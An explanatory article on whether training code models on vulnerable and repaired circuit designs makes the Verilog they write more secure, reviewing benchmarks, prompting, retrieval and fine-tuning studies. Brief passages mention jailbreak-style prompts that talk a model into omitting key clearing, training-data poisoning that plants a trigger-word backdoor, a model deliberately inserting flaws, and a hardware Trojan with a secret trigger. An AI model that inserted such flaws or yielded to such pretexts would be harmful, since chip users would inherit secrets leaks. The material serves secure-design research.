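# Training code models on hardware vulnerabilities: does it make the designs they write more secure?

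## What does it mean to train a code model on hardware vulnerabilities?

Code models are large language models that write program code from a description in ordinary language. They can also write hardware designs, because engineers describe digital circuits as text in a hardware description language (HDL) such as Verilog or VHDL. Many of the designs they write work as described but are insecure. In *Unsaid, Unsafe?*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models functional descriptions of circuit modules. The resulting designs passed functional tests in about 73–79% of cases but security tests in only 14–35%.

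Training a code model on hardware vulnerabilities means continuing its training on circuit designs with known security flaws, usually alongside repaired versions of the same designs, in the hope that it will stop writing such flaws itself. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) propose this as future work in *Large Language Model for Verilog Code Generation*, a review of 102 papers. In a single sentence, they suggest that fine-tuning on adversarial examples of hardware flaws "may improve model robustness against both intentional and unintentional security weaknesses". They offer no experiment to support this and do not define "adversarial example". Another version of the text gives only the label "Adversarial Hardening" and seven words of explanation. Most of the proposal's terms therefore need to be defined before anyone can ask whether it works.

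### From specification to silicon

In the review, Yang and colleagues divide chipmaking into seven phases. Architects first write a specification of what the chip must do. Designers turn it into code at the register-transfer level (RTL), which describes how data moves between registers, a circuit's small storage cells, on each clock tick. Verification engineers then simulate that code with testbenches, programs that feed inputs to the simulated circuit and check its outputs. If something is wrong, they send the design back. A synthesis tool translates the verified RTL into a netlist of logic gates and their connections. Other tools place the gates on the die and route the wires. After physical checks of design rules, timing and signal integrity, the team prepares the manufacturing files and sends them off for a trial chip, a step called tape-out. If the trial chip passes its physical tests,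 mass production starts.

Code models work mainly in the first three phases of hardware design, where a specification becomes RTL and simulation shows whether the RTL works as intended. Later phases build on that RTL, so a synthesis tool will translate any security flaws in it into gates along with the rest of the design.

This is also why a flaw is more serious in hardware than in software. A software company can usually send its customers a patch, but nobody can change the gates in a chip that is already inside a phone. Yang, Hu and colleagues argue that security in RTL deserves more attention than it has had for this reason. Firmware, the low-level software that operates a chip, can sometimes work around a bad module by switching it off or cleaning up what it leaves behind, but removing the faulty logic requires making a new chip.

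### An encryption module that keeps its key

Engineers classify these flaws with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses that the non-profit MITRE publishes and a wider community helps write. Each entry describes a type of mistake rather than a bug in a particular product. For example, CWE-226, *Sensitive Information in Resource Not Removed Before Reuse*, describes a product that releases a resource, such as a piece of memory, for others to use without first clearing the information in it.

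Take a small module that encrypts one block of data at a time, where each request brings its own 128-bit key. The module copies the key into a register called `key_reg`, calculates for a number of clock cycles, puts the encrypted block on its output and raises a signal called `done`. Software can read the module's registers over the bus that connects it to the rest of the chip. The part of the code that handles the key might look like this:

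```verilog
// Insecure: the key stays until the next request or a reset
always @(posedge clk or negedge rst_n) begin
  if (!rst_n)
    key_reg <= 128'd0;
  else if (load)
    key_reg <= key_in;
end
```

Or like this:

```verilog
// Secure: the key also goes on completion, error and abort
always @(posedge clk or negedge rst_n) begin
  if (!rst_n)
    key_reg <= 128'd0;
  else if (finish || fault || abort)
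    key_reg <= 128'd0;
  else if (load)
    key_reg <= key_in;
end
```

An `always` block of this type describes what a register does at each rising edge of the clock, or when the reset signal `rst_n` goes low. The signal `load` is high for the one cycle in which the module accepts a request, `finish` is high in the last cycle of the calculation, `fault` reports an internal error, and `abort` means the user has cancelled. The rest of the module is the same in both versions and never raises `load` together with any of the other three. The secure version therefore clears the key at the same clock edge that `done` goes high. In the insecure version, the key stays in the register after the calculation ends, and if the operating system hands the module to another program, that program can read the previous user's key.

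In *Unsaid, Unsafe?*, Yang and colleagues derive three requirements from MITRE's guidance on CWE-226. The module must overwrite every element that holds a secret before it completes, and it must do the same when it stops on an error or an abort. It must also not show left-over values on its ports between completion and the next write. The two added lines of Verilog meet all three requirements for `key_reg`. A real cipher would also hold intermediate values in other registers, which would need the same treatment.

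Two designs like these form a vulnerability pair: one insecure, one secure, and otherwise alike in behaviour. Functional tests cannot separate them. A design $V$ passes a set of tests $T$ when

$$\forall t \in T:\ \mathrm{sim}(V,t) = \mathrm{expected}(t)$$

that is, when for every test the simulated output equals the expected output. The tests for this module supply a key and a block of data, wait for `done`, and compare the encrypted block with the right answer. Both versions give the right answer every time, since the key is in place for as long as the calculation needs it. More tests of the same type would not help either, because the difference lies in a register that none of them reads. Formal equivalence checking, in which a tool proves mathematically that two designs behave alike, would find the difference if the comparison included what software can read over the bus. But it only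 compares a design with a reference. If the reference is the leaky version, the check rejects the secure one.

A test written for the purpose does separate them. It runs an encryption, waits for `done`, reads `key_reg` over the bus and reports a failure unless the value is zero, then repeats this after an error and after an abort. But somebody has to know that the test is needed, and a functional specification often doesn't indicate that. Yang, Hu and colleagues looked at OpenTitan, an open-source security chip whose developers must record the countermeasures in each module. They counted 283 countermeasures across 28 modules, all of them in separate machine-readable configuration files and none only in the functional description. A model given only the functional description would miss them.

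The example is a toy, but it shows a real type of mistake. MITRE's *CWE-1239*, a more specific entry about hardware registers, gives a flawed and a repaired version of a module from the buggy chip design used in the 2021 HACK@DAC competition. The module computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash. The flawed version keeps the message in sixteen 32-bit registers and clears them only on a reset, so anyone with access to the bus could read the old message between operations. The repaired version also sets all sixteen registers to zero once the hash is ready. A module that can also fail or be cancelled would have to clear them in those cases too.

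The same entry shows that whether a design is insecure depends partly on how the hardware and its user divide responsibility. MITRE asks for a policy for every register that might hold sensitive data, stating when to clear it and whether the hardware or its user starts the clearing. The first version of the code may be acceptable if the firmware reliably overwrites `key_reg` after each request, but not if nothing is known about the firmware. A person or tool that labels a lone module as vulnerable in training data is therefore making an assumption about the rest of the system. Better Verilog also cannot prevent every leak. MITRE notes that memory cells can change physically when they hold the same value repeatedly, so an attacker with laboratory equipment may recover data after the digital value is gone.

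### Fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a symbol, and for each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In the supervised form each example is a pair, a description $x$ and the code $y$ that the trainer wants in reply, and the training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ so as to reduce

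$$L(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\ \sum_{j=1}^{n} -\log p_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of examples, $n$ is the number of tokens in $y$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the $j$-th token once it has seen the description and the tokens before it. The sum is large when the model gave the wanted tokens a low probability. Each training step moves the parameters a little in the direction that makes it smaller.

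The formula has no term for security, so training makes whichever `always` block $\mathcal{D}$ gives as the wanted answer more probable, whether it leaks the key or clears it. If the aim is security, "training on vulnerabilities" therefore has to mean more than adding vulnerable code to the training data. The flaw has to go somewhere other than the wanted answer. For example, it can go in the input, with the repaired code as the reply, or in a comparison, as the version the model should avoid. A second difficulty is that the two versions of the key register differ by only two lines, and in a module of several hundred lines the plain sum gives each token in those two lines no more weight than any other.

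Updating every parameter of a large model is expensive. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of the expense by freezing the original weights and training a small correction to them. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. For one such matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA uses

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $r$, the rank, is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. Only $B$ and $A$ change during training. With $d = k = 4096$ and $r = 8$, that makes 65,536 trainable numbers in place of about 16.8 million, or 0.4%. A variant, QLoRA, saves memory as well by storing the frozen weights at a precision of four bits.

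With these savings, a university laboratory can run the experiment. FreeV, one of the models in the review, is the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 adapted to Verilog with LoRA at rank 8. Yang and colleagues conclude that LoRA does as well as full fine-tuning on well-curated data, and that data quality matters more than how the model's weights are updated. The Verilog studies they draw on mostly measured whether code works, not whether it is secure, so the claim about data quality is still a plausible guess for security.

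### What is an adversarial example here?

The phrase has at least four meanings, and each would lead to a different training set.

The oldest meaning comes from research on image classifiers, where a change to a picture that no person would notice makes the model give the wrong label. For Verilog, the equivalent is a small change to the wording of a description. For example, a model might write a secure register when the description uses the term "key register", but leave out the logic that clears it when the same description uses "operand buffer" instead. An engineer who read the whole description would see no difference between the two requests. Training against this would mean collecting many rewordings of one description and pairing all of them with secure code.

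An adversarial example can also be a design deliberately built to contain a flaw. The insecure block above would count, and so would a harder case in which the code clears a copy of the key but leaves the original in place. With this kind of example, the training set consists of vulnerability pairs, and the people who build it try to make the flaws varied and hard to spot.

Other writers would use the phrase for a manipulative prompt that persuades the model to write the flaw. For example, a user might claim that test engineers need the key to stay readable and ask the model to leave out the step that clears it. If the model would normally refuse such a request, a prompt that gets around the refusal is a jailbreak. In this sense of the phrase, the training set would pair manipulative requests with refusals, or with secure code that ignores the pretext.

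Finally, an adversarial example may be an output that someone found by attacking the model being trained. A person or program searches for ordinary requests that lead the current model to write leaky code, adds each failure and its repair to the training set, retrains the model, and repeats the search. Unlike a fixed collection of flawed designs, these examples reflect the model's current weaknesses and change as it improves.

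The review's phrase "adversarial examples of hardware vulnerabilities" best fits the flawed designs, because a reworded description is not an example of a vulnerability. The manipulative prompt is an unlikely reading, since the review treats jailbreaks and adversarial attacks on models as separate open problems and lists red-teaming (organised attempts to make a system fail) as a separate remedy. Reworded descriptions remain possible, because the stated goal is "robustness", which usually means resistance to perturbed inputs, and the shorter version of the proposal doesn't mention vulnerabilities. Outputs found by attack are also possible, since red-teaming would produce exactly the failures that fine-tuning needs. The text doesn't settle which is meant. A loose definition, any training or test case built to expose a security failure, covers all four, but a good result with one kind would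 be weak evidence about the others, and a model trained on many leaky designs may still write one that doesn't clear the "operand buffer".

### Accidental and deliberate weaknesses

The proposal is also meant to protect against both unintentional and intentional weaknesses. In the review, unintentional weaknesses arise because a model lacks hardware knowledge, and intentional ones are backdoors that an attacker introduces by poisoning the training data. This definition of intentional is narrow, because a user may also ask for a flaw, an attacker may add one to the finished design, or the model itself may insert one deliberately.

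The code often doesn't show how a flaw got there. The same insecure key register could come from a designer who never thought about clearing it, a model that imitated many public examples without clearing, or a model whose poisoned training data taught it to drop the clearing whenever a certain rare word appears in the request. MITRE similarly writes in CWE-1239 that when an encryption module leaves intermediate results in readable registers, the cause "might be unintentional or intentional", though by intentional it means only a designer who wanted a quick fix. A test that reads `key_reg` after `done` will catch the flaw whatever its origin, and training examples that teach a model to clear keys don't need a label for motive.

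The overlap is only partial, because somebody who plants a flaw can choose one that no careless engineer would write. A hardware Trojan is malicious logic hidden in a circuit. It usually has a trigger, which is a rare condition that activates it, and a payload, which does the harm. Suppose an attacker takes the secure version of the module and adds a condition that makes it skip the clearing when the data block equals a single secret 128-bit value. The modified module passes every functional test. It also passes the security test that caught the careless version, unless the tester picks that value, which has a 1 in $2^{128}$ chance of happening with a random block. A training set of ordinary leaky and repaired key registers would contain nothing that resembles this Trojan.

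## How often do code models write insecure hardware, and can better prompts fix it?

The security pass rates of 14–35% come from SecRTL-Gen, a benchmark that Yang and colleagues released in August 2026 with *Unsaid, Unsafe?*. They took 98 modules from four open-source chip projects and wrote each in Verilog, SystemVerilog, VHDL, and Python with the Amaranth hardware library, for a total of 392 tasks. The modules cover five families of weakness, all on MITRE's 2025 list of the most important hardware weaknesses: secrets that stay behind after use, as in the key register (26 modules); poor isolation between users of a shared resource (23); hardware features that software can reach when it shouldn't (26); protected memory ranges that overlap (7); and registers with faulty access control (16).

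Each task has a functional specification, a secure reference design and two testbenches, one for function and one for security. The specification describes the ports, the reset behaviour and the rules of any state machine, but deliberately omits the security requirements. The security testbench attacks the module through its ports, for example by reading a buffer after a transaction has finished or requesting access from a privilege level without permission. Three engineers with at least three years in industry reviewed every task independently, then discussed their disagreements until they agreed.

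The tests work only through the ports, so they can find only weaknesses that show there. The benchmark doesn't cover side channels, such as leaks through power use, or attacks that force errors in the circuit.

### Naming the weakness in the prompt

Yang and colleagues gave five models the tasks with three different prompts. The plain prompt contained only the specification. The self-analysis prompt told the model to write a security analysis before the code. The CWE prompt gave the number and title of the relevant CWE entry and asked the model to work out what duties follow from it. Every model did every task five times with each prompt. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the averages over the four languages were:

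| Prompt | Passes functional tests | Passes security tests | Passes both | Works but is insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 73.4% | 14.5% | 8.4% | 65.0% |
| Self-analysis | 61.1% | 57.0% | 45.0% | 16.1% |
| CWE | 58.0% | 61.4% | 50.0% | 8.0% |

Compared with the plain prompt, the CWE prompt cut the share of working designs that were insecure from almost nine in ten to about one in seven, but it raised the share of designs that did not work from 27% to 42%. The other four models followed the same pattern. On average across all five, the CWE prompt raised the security rate from 23.3% to 59.4% and lowered the functional rate from 76.3% to 60.1%. A high functional rate did not guarantee a high security rate. With the plain prompt, MiniMax-M3 had the highest functional rate (79.4%) but a security rate of only 20.1%.

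The share of attempts that pass both the functional and the security tests matters most. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), which tests software, notes that an attempt that implements nothing passes every security test.

Yang and colleagues do not trace why security prompts break so many designs, but results from software suggest a possible explanation. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) describes six programming tasks that a model solved without security requirements but failed when they were added. In four of the six, the code was stricter than the task allowed. For example, one program required a password of at least eight characters, while the test used "pass1". The other two failures were ordinary coding errors. If hardware is similar, some designs fail because they are stricter than the tests allow, and others contain real mistakes, such as clearing an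 output register one cycle too early, before the next circuit has read it.

### A wider test, mostly written by language models

SecRTL-Gen is carefully checked but narrow. *HardSecBench* (Chen, Shuai and colleagues, 2026) covers 76 CWE entries, using tasks written by language models, some in Verilog and some in C for firmware. In one example, a configuration register has a write-once lock. The generated code enforces the lock when software writes to the register normally but does not enforce it for direct memory access, and it still passes ordinary read and write tests.

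To build each task, an agent called the Architect expanded a CWE entry into a specification that listed functional requirements and protections separately. A second agent, the Expert, wrote a secure reference design from it. A third, the Tester, wrote a test for each requirement without seeing the Expert's code, so that the tests would not merely mirror it. When the code failed a test, an Arbiter agent examined the simulation results and decided whether the specification, the code or the test was at fault. The agents then revised their work until all three were consistent.

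This produced 1,170 tasks. Chen and colleagues kept a task only if its tests exercised at least 80% of the code and caught at least half of the mutants, which are copies of the reference design with a small fault added. That left 924 tasks, 599 in Verilog and 325 in C. The remaining tests caught 70% of mutants on average, so some insecure designs may have passed. Experts checked a random sample of 100 tasks and found them largely sound, which is weaker assurance than the full review done for SecRTL-Gen.

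The models under test were given only the functional requirements. In the single-attempt setting, they could fix compilation errors but received no test results. Across 18 models, functional pass rates ranged from 73.7% to 93.9% and security pass rates from 28.1% to 42.5%. The security rates are higher than SecRTL-Gen's but not directly comparable, because they count individual requirements rather than whole designs. A module with two of its three protections gets credit for two here, while in SecRTL-Gen one failed check fails the module. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored highest on both measures, but it also powered all the agents that built the benchmark, which may have given it an advantage.

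Results also varied widely by type of weakness. Models did worst on weaknesses involving power, clocks, temperature and resets, and on those involving memory and storage. Many of the failures involved behaviour over time, such as keeping a state machine consistent or passing signals between parts of a circuit that run on different clocks.

### Why fixing bugs doesn't fix security

Engineers rarely accept a model's first attempt, so Chen and colleagues also ran a repair loop. For up to five rounds, the model under test revised its code using a second model's report of functional failures. Functional pass rates rose to 93–98%, but security pass rates rose only 4 to 12 points, to 37–46%.

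The larger gains went mostly to weaker coders. Qwen3-Coder-30B went from 73.7% to 95.9% on function and from 28.1% to 39.6% on security, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview gained less than four points on each. A likely reason is that some of the weaker model's designs had failed their security tests because they barely worked. Functional feedback doesn't help once a design works, so this loop would never fix the leaky key register.

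Trying again doesn't help much either. Suppose a model writes $n$ versions of a design and $c$ of them meet a certain requirement. The chance that a random choice of $k$ versions includes at least one that meets it is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Pass@$k$ is the chance that at least one of $k$ versions of a design meets a security requirement, averaged over all requirements. After repair, Claude Opus 4.5's security score was 42.9% with one version and 45.7% with five. The gain is small because the model leaves out the same protections nearly every time. If the omissions were random, five attempts would catch many more of them.

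Yang and colleagues found the same with MAGE, a system in which several agents write candidate designs, test them and debug them. In a single run with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SecRTL-Gen, 7.9% of MAGE's designs passed both sets of tests, no better than with the plain prompt. Adding an agent that wrote security tests raised this to 24.2%, but took about 85,000 tokens per task. The CWE prompt, which adds one line about the weakness and an instruction to think about it, had reached 50.0%.

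### Do models lack the knowledge, or fail to use it?

A model may leave a key in a register because it never learned that this is dangerous, or because it doesn't apply what it learned unless the prompt mentions security. A reminder with no technical content can help distinguish the two. Such a reminder cannot supply missing knowledge, so if security improves after one, the model must already have had the knowledge.

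On SecRTL-Gen, security rose from 23.3% with the plain prompt to 54.2% with the self-analysis prompt, which names no particular weakness. Adding the CWE entry raised it to 59.4%. Yang and colleagues stress that self-analysis does not replace CWE knowledge, and the CWE prompt did score higher on average for every model. But self-analysis alone produced 31 of the 36 points gained. Even the CWE prompt contains little more than the entry's title, so the model still has to supply the fix from its training. The main problem for these five models is that they do not apply the security knowledge they already have.

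In HardSecBench, Chen and colleagues tested stronger and weaker models with three kinds of prompt: one with only functional requirements, one that added a general security reminder, and one that added a hint naming specific classes of vulnerability. Several closed models improved noticeably with the general reminder and more with the specific hint. Smaller open models improved little even with the specific hint. Without a hint, general coding ability and security did not correlate significantly. After functional repair, for instance, the small Qwen3-14B met 40.6% of security requirements and Claude Opus 4.5 met 42.9%, although Claude is far better at writing Verilog. With either the reminder or the specific hint, models that were better at coding also wrote clearly more secure designs.

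Large and small models seem to fail at about the same rate for different reasons. The large ones have knowledge they do not use, while the small ones often have less to use or cannot turn it into working code. Chen and colleagues attribute the small models' failures to limited capability, but their results with hints don't show whether these models lack security knowledge or general skill. SecRTL-Gen doesn't settle this because it tested only five frontier models. In software, *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) found that when the compact and flagship versions of a model differed significantly in security, the compact one was almost always worse, though the difference shrank in newer generations.

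Training therefore needs to make a large model do by default what it already does when reminded about security. Its training examples should pair secure code with ordinary specifications that don't mention security. If every example contained a reminder, the model would learn to respond to reminders, which it already does. A developer might get the secure code from the model itself by adding a reminder, keeping the designs that pass both testbenches, and removing the reminder before training. But the fine-tuned model would have to do better than the original model does with a reminder in the prompt. If a fine-tuned DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed both sets of tests 45% of the time, the training would only have saved users from typing an instruction.

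A small model probably needs examples of many different weaknesses and their repairs, as well as enough general skill to build on. Chen and colleagues did see some improvement in the security of small models' designs after training the models on Verilog.

Neither explanation covers failures that occur because the specification leaves out a fact that security depends on, such as which privilege level may change a certain register. Training on other chips can teach a model sensible defaults, like clearing keys, but it can't teach the policy for this chip, so somebody still has to supply it.

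### Looking up the weakness

If the problem is partly missing information, a tool can find that information and add it to the prompt without training the code model. *SecV* (Fan, Xia and Kuang, 2025) did this for Verilog with a knowledge graph, a network of short statements that link one thing to another. A language model extracted the statements from MITRE's hardware CWE text. One statement is that a faulty state machine leads to an undefined state. A smaller model, fine-tuned on MITRE's documents, flagged badly formed or contradictory statements and sent them back for correction.

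When a user asks for a module, a language model picks out key terms in the description and matches them to entries in the graph. It then follows links outward one step at a time, discarding information it rates as irrelevant, and stops after three steps or once it rates the information as sufficient. For a state machine, this search might return advice to define every possible state and handle unexpected inputs. The final prompt contains the user's description, the advice and some example code.

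Fan and colleagues report that SecV raised GPT-4's security rate from 60.9% to 82.6%, or from 14 to 19 of the 23 test designs. The model had five attempts at each design, and a design counted as secure if any working attempt passed the security test. This rule is generous, because if attempts were independent, a model that wrote a secure version only 30% of the time would pass 83% of designs. The test designs came from the CWE catalogue, with MITRE's secure versions as the reference. The graph drew on the same catalogue, so some of the retrieved examples may have been close to the answers.

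SecV also helped smaller models. RTLCoder, which has 6.7 billion parameters, went from 8 secure designs to 12. This doesn't quite fit with the weak response of small models in HardSecBench. Perhaps small models benefit more from a worked example of a fix than from the name of a weakness, though a gain of four designs is weak evidence.

*RESCUE* (Shi and Zhang, 2025), a method for generating secure software, instead draws its reference material from 704 real vulnerabilities and their fixes. It groups these by CWE type and uses GPT-4o to condense each group into guidelines and a summary of typical causes. It also cuts each code example down to the statements that matter for security, because unrelated code can distract the model. For a new task, the model first writes a draft and an analysis of what might go wrong. RESCUE uses both to find the most relevant guidelines and example, then adds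 these to the prompt for the final code.

The 704 examples are the training set of SafeCoder, a method that fine-tunes models to write secure software, so RESCUE's retrieval and SafeCoder's training drew on the same data. On a software benchmark of 94 security-sensitive tasks, RESCUE produced more code that was both correct and secure than any of five other methods, with an average lead of 4.8 points over the second-best. SafeCoder was one of the five, but was compared only on the three models that Shi and Zhang were able to fine-tune. *SEEK* (2026), a later method, criticises RESCUE for treating its guidelines and examples as largely independent items and uses a knowledge graph instead.

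Yang and colleagues rebuilt SecV and RESCUE for hardware and ran both on SecRTL-Gen with the same five models. 49.6% of designs passed both sets of tests with SecV, and 51.4% with RESCUE. With the CWE prompt, for which the experimenters had looked up the right weakness, 50.2% passed. So both methods do about as well as a user who already knows what to worry about, which is useful because most users don't. But the self-analysis prompt reached 45.6% without any reference material, so building and searching a knowledge base added only four to six points.

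### Working out the missing duties

Yang and colleagues' own method, RTL-Obliger, uses fixed rules to determine which register to clear and when, then gives this information to the language model. With only general advice about a weakness, the model has to work this out itself.

It first has a language model turn the specification into a structured list of storage elements and the operations on them. The list gives each element's type, how long its contents last and how sensitive they are, and the phase in which each operation happens. All the labels come from a small fixed vocabulary. For the encryption module, one entry would label `key_reg` as a register, reusable and secret, and another would record that the module loads a value into it.

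The method also has a library of patterns derived from MITRE's CWE definitions. A pattern describes a risky situation and the protection that should go with it. The pattern for left-over secrets looks for a reusable, secret element that the module writes to, and expects an operation that clears it at the end. An ordinary program, with no language model involved, compares the list with the pattern. If $E_w$ is the set of elements that the module writes to in the risky way and $M$ is the set that already has the expected protection, the program computes

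$$U = E_w \setminus M$$

the elements that lack protection. If the risky situation is present and $U$ is not empty, the program fills in a template. In this case, $U$ contains `key_reg`, and the output is a sentence saying that `key_reg` needs clearing when the operation is done.

The program tends to report too many duties, so a language model checks them against the specification and rejects those that don't apply, but it isn't allowed to add any. The code-writing model then drafts the module from the functional specification alone and edits the draft to meet each remaining duty. Drafting first is meant to protect the module's function, since a small edit should break less than writing everything at once with security in mind.

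On average over the five models, 61.6% of the designs passed both sets of tests, about ten points more than with RESCUE. Most of the lead came from function, with 71.9% of designs working against 56.9% with RESCUE. The security rate was 69.5% against 63.8%. Yang and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro with each part of the method removed in turn. When a language model proposed the duties instead of the matching program, the security rate fell from 69.8% to 59.4%, about the level of the CWE prompt. Models that have learned about a weakness and are reasoning about it still miss some of the places where it applies. This suggests that training examples should show the exact register and moment, as vulnerability pairs do, and not just describe weaknesses in general.

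Most of the remaining failures happened in the final edit. Of the 3,765 designs that failed, 73% came from runs in which the model received a list of duties but still wrote code that was insecure, broken or both. In another 21%, the matching program missed the relevant weakness. This could happen if, for example, the language model mislabels a key as public at the start because it appears in the specification as an "operand buffer".

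These results probably make RTL-Obliger look somewhat better than it is. The same team built the benchmark, the method and the hardware versions of its two rivals. RTL-Obliger's pattern library covers the same five families of weakness as the benchmark. The rivals' reference material covered those families too, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but it doesn't show how any of the three methods would handle a sixth family. When the library has no pattern for a weakness, RTL-Obliger falls back on a general request to make the draft safer. Still, for these five families, a hardware model trained on vulnerabilities would need to score above about 62% on this benchmark to be the better option, unless its users wanted to avoid RTL-Obliger's extra steps.

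### The strongest models of late 2026

Yang and colleagues ran all five models without extended reasoning, the mode in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers. The self-analysis prompt, which more than doubled the average security rate, is a simple form of such reasoning. A model that reasons at length might therefore consider security unasked, though HardSecBench gives some reason to doubt it. It included OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5 models, which reason before answering, and in a single attempt they met 36–40% of security requirements, within the range of the other models. In software, *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* tested Claude Opus 4.5 with extended thinking. Without a reminder about the relevant weaknesses, 61% of its programs were correct and secure, compared with 82% when it was reminded. With the reminder, 96% of the programs worked, so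 it did not seem to reduce function much. The experiment had only 28 tasks, too few to be sure of the reminder's effect on either security or function.

No published work appears to measure how often the strongest models of late 2026 write insecure hardware. *CPU-Eval* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and five open models on 339 modules from six real processors, but it reports only whether the code works, not whether it is secure. Its results do suggest treating functional scores from other benchmarks with caution. The seven models' average pass rate was 45 points lower than on VerilogEval, a standard set of small Verilog problems. Claude Opus 5 also did better on modules from a popular open-source processor than on modules of similar length from an obscure one, perhaps because it had seen the popular one in training. SecRTL-Gen also takes its modules from public projects, so its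 scores may be somewhat high for the same reason.

The closest thing to evidence on newer models is a single project. In *From FIPS to FPGA with LLM Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) used Claude agents, mostly Opus 5.5 and the Fable 5 series, to move a cryptographic accelerator to a new card. Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 had produced most of the earlier version, which is described in *AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* (2026). That version contained four security flaws that the standard known-answer tests had missed. Two let a hostile host computer recover a protected key. The other two were missing checks in signature verification, which matter only when someone submits a malformed signature. The new project inherited all four flaws, and they went unnoticed for the project's first 7 to 13 weeks, until Opus 5.5 agents found them.

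Park and colleagues then tested how much the request matters. When they told Opus 5.5 which part of the old design to review, it found every known flaw in that part in all 54 sessions. When they gave it the whole design and a plain request for a review, it found both key flaws in all six sessions, but found one of the two missing signature checks in only three sessions and the other in only one. This looks like the pattern in the benchmarks, where a model has learned enough but needs direction to apply it. But reviewing code is different from writing it, and Opus 5.5 is newer than most of the models that made the mistakes, so it may also have learned more.

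Telling the model where to look did not always work either. Park and colleagues planted new one-line flaws and again told the model which part to review. It found the flaws in the signature checks in all 20 sessions, but those in the key-handling logic in only 3 of 20. Formal checks, which prove mathematically whether a design has a given property, flagged all the key-handling flaws, although Park and colleagues had added one of those checks for the experiment.

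## How does supervised training on vulnerable and repaired code work, and what has it achieved for software?

Training might make models write secure code without being asked. Researchers have published several ways to do this for software, mostly in C, C++ and Python, and a hardware developer could use any of them. The studies below all check generated code with CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, which searches source code for known patterns of weakness without running it. They count a program as secure if CodeQL finds nothing, which is weaker evidence than passing a testbench that attacks the running design.

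### Imitating repaired code

The simplest method is ordinary supervised fine-tuning in which every target output is a repaired program. For the key register, the training example pairs the module's description with the version that clears the key and omits the leaky version.

The two versions are the same through the reset branch and the `else if (` that follows it, where the secure one then has `finish` and the leaky one has `load`. Suppose the model gives `load` a probability of 0.8 here and `finish` 0.1, and treat each name as one token. `finish` then adds −ln(0.1) = 2.30 to the loss. Probabilities sum to one, so when training raises the probability of `finish`, most of the increase comes from `load`. Imitating the secure version therefore makes the flaw less likely, but may not remove it. If training stops with `finish` at 0.4 and `load` at 0.5, the loss at this token has fallen to 0.92,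 yet half the time the model still writes the version that leaks the key.

Training may well stop early, because plain fine-tuning gives no extra weight to the few tokens that matter for security. In *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, He, Vero and colleagues (2024) collected software fixes that changed only about 9% of a program's tokens on average.

Wang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, found a direct indication of this problem. They fine-tuned each of six open code models twice, once on the secure halves of 803 vulnerability pairs and once on the insecure halves. Between 86% and 96% of the weight changes had the same sign in both cases, although opposite lessons should move the weights in opposite directions. Most of what a model learns from secure examples is apparently also learnable from insecure ones, such as the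 format of the task and the style of the code.

The measured gains from imitation are correspondingly small. Li, Rabbi and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploratory Study on Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Secure Code Generation*, trained two models of 7 billion parameters on the corrected code from 4,900 commits (recorded changes to a project) that fixed vulnerabilities. The commits came from 580 C and C++ projects and touched 14,622 files. Li and colleagues prepared this material in four ways: as whole files, as the functions that contained a changed line, as the nearest enclosing blocks, and as the changed lines alone. They then gave each model 26 security-sensitive tasks in C and 26 in C++, with 30 attempts at each. With LoRA, these shares of the compilable programs were secure:

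| Training data | CodeGen2, C | CodeGen2, C++ | CodeLlama, C | CodeLlama, C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0% | 62.4% | 60.4% | 59.7% |
| Whole files | 58.8% | 62.4% | 60.7% | 61.4% |
| Functions | 60.1% | 64.2% | 60.3% | 65.1% |
| Blocks | 62.4% | 63.6% | 60.7% | 61.7% |
| Lines | 59.1% | 60.8% | 56.3% | 59.4% |

Training on whole files barely improved security. Functions and blocks mostly worked better, probably because the fix makes up more of each example. Training on isolated lines lowered security in three of the four columns. A line like `key_reg <= 128'd0;` shows how to clear a register but not when to do it.

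Li and colleagues report security improvements of 6.4 percentage points for C and 5.4 for C++. Each is the best result from 16 combinations of model, data and training method, so chance probably accounts for some of the gain. In C++, the share of CodeLlama's compiled programs that were secure rose after training, but the number of secure programs fell from 384 to 343 because fewer programs compiled (527 of 780, down from 643). The C result is stronger, since the number of secure programs from CodeGen2 rose from 403 to 444.

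The most common compilation error was the use of undeclared names. Training on functions and blocks may encourage this, because such examples omit the surrounding declarations. The CodeGen2 version that scored best on C security solved 7.3% of a separate set of 164 C++ problems at the first attempt, down from 9.9%. Li and colleagues found no significant difference on most individual problems, but with ten attempts per problem they could have detected only large differences.

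They also looked for signs that the models had learned particular fixes. In one task, the program has to check that an array index is neither too large nor negative. The training data contained 88 similar checks, and CodeGen2's secure answers rose from 16 to 19 out of 30. That fits with the model learning the pattern, but a change of three answers could easily be due to chance.

### Training a few vectors on repaired programs

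In a three-page conference poster, *Insecure Coding Habits Die Hard*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2025) tried imitation with far fewer trainable parameters, less than 1% of the total. They tested two methods, both of which leave the model's original weights unchanged. Prompt tuning places a few trainable vectors in front of the model's input, where the words of an instruction would normally go. Prefix tuning adds such vectors at every layer. They used ten vectors in each case.

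The training data came from 37,540 flawed C programs in CodeNet, a public collection of solutions to programming problems. Hand-written rules repaired the programs, for example by adding a check that a request for memory succeeded. CodeQL found no remaining flaws in 33,975 of the repaired programs, and the models were trained to write these from the original problem descriptions.

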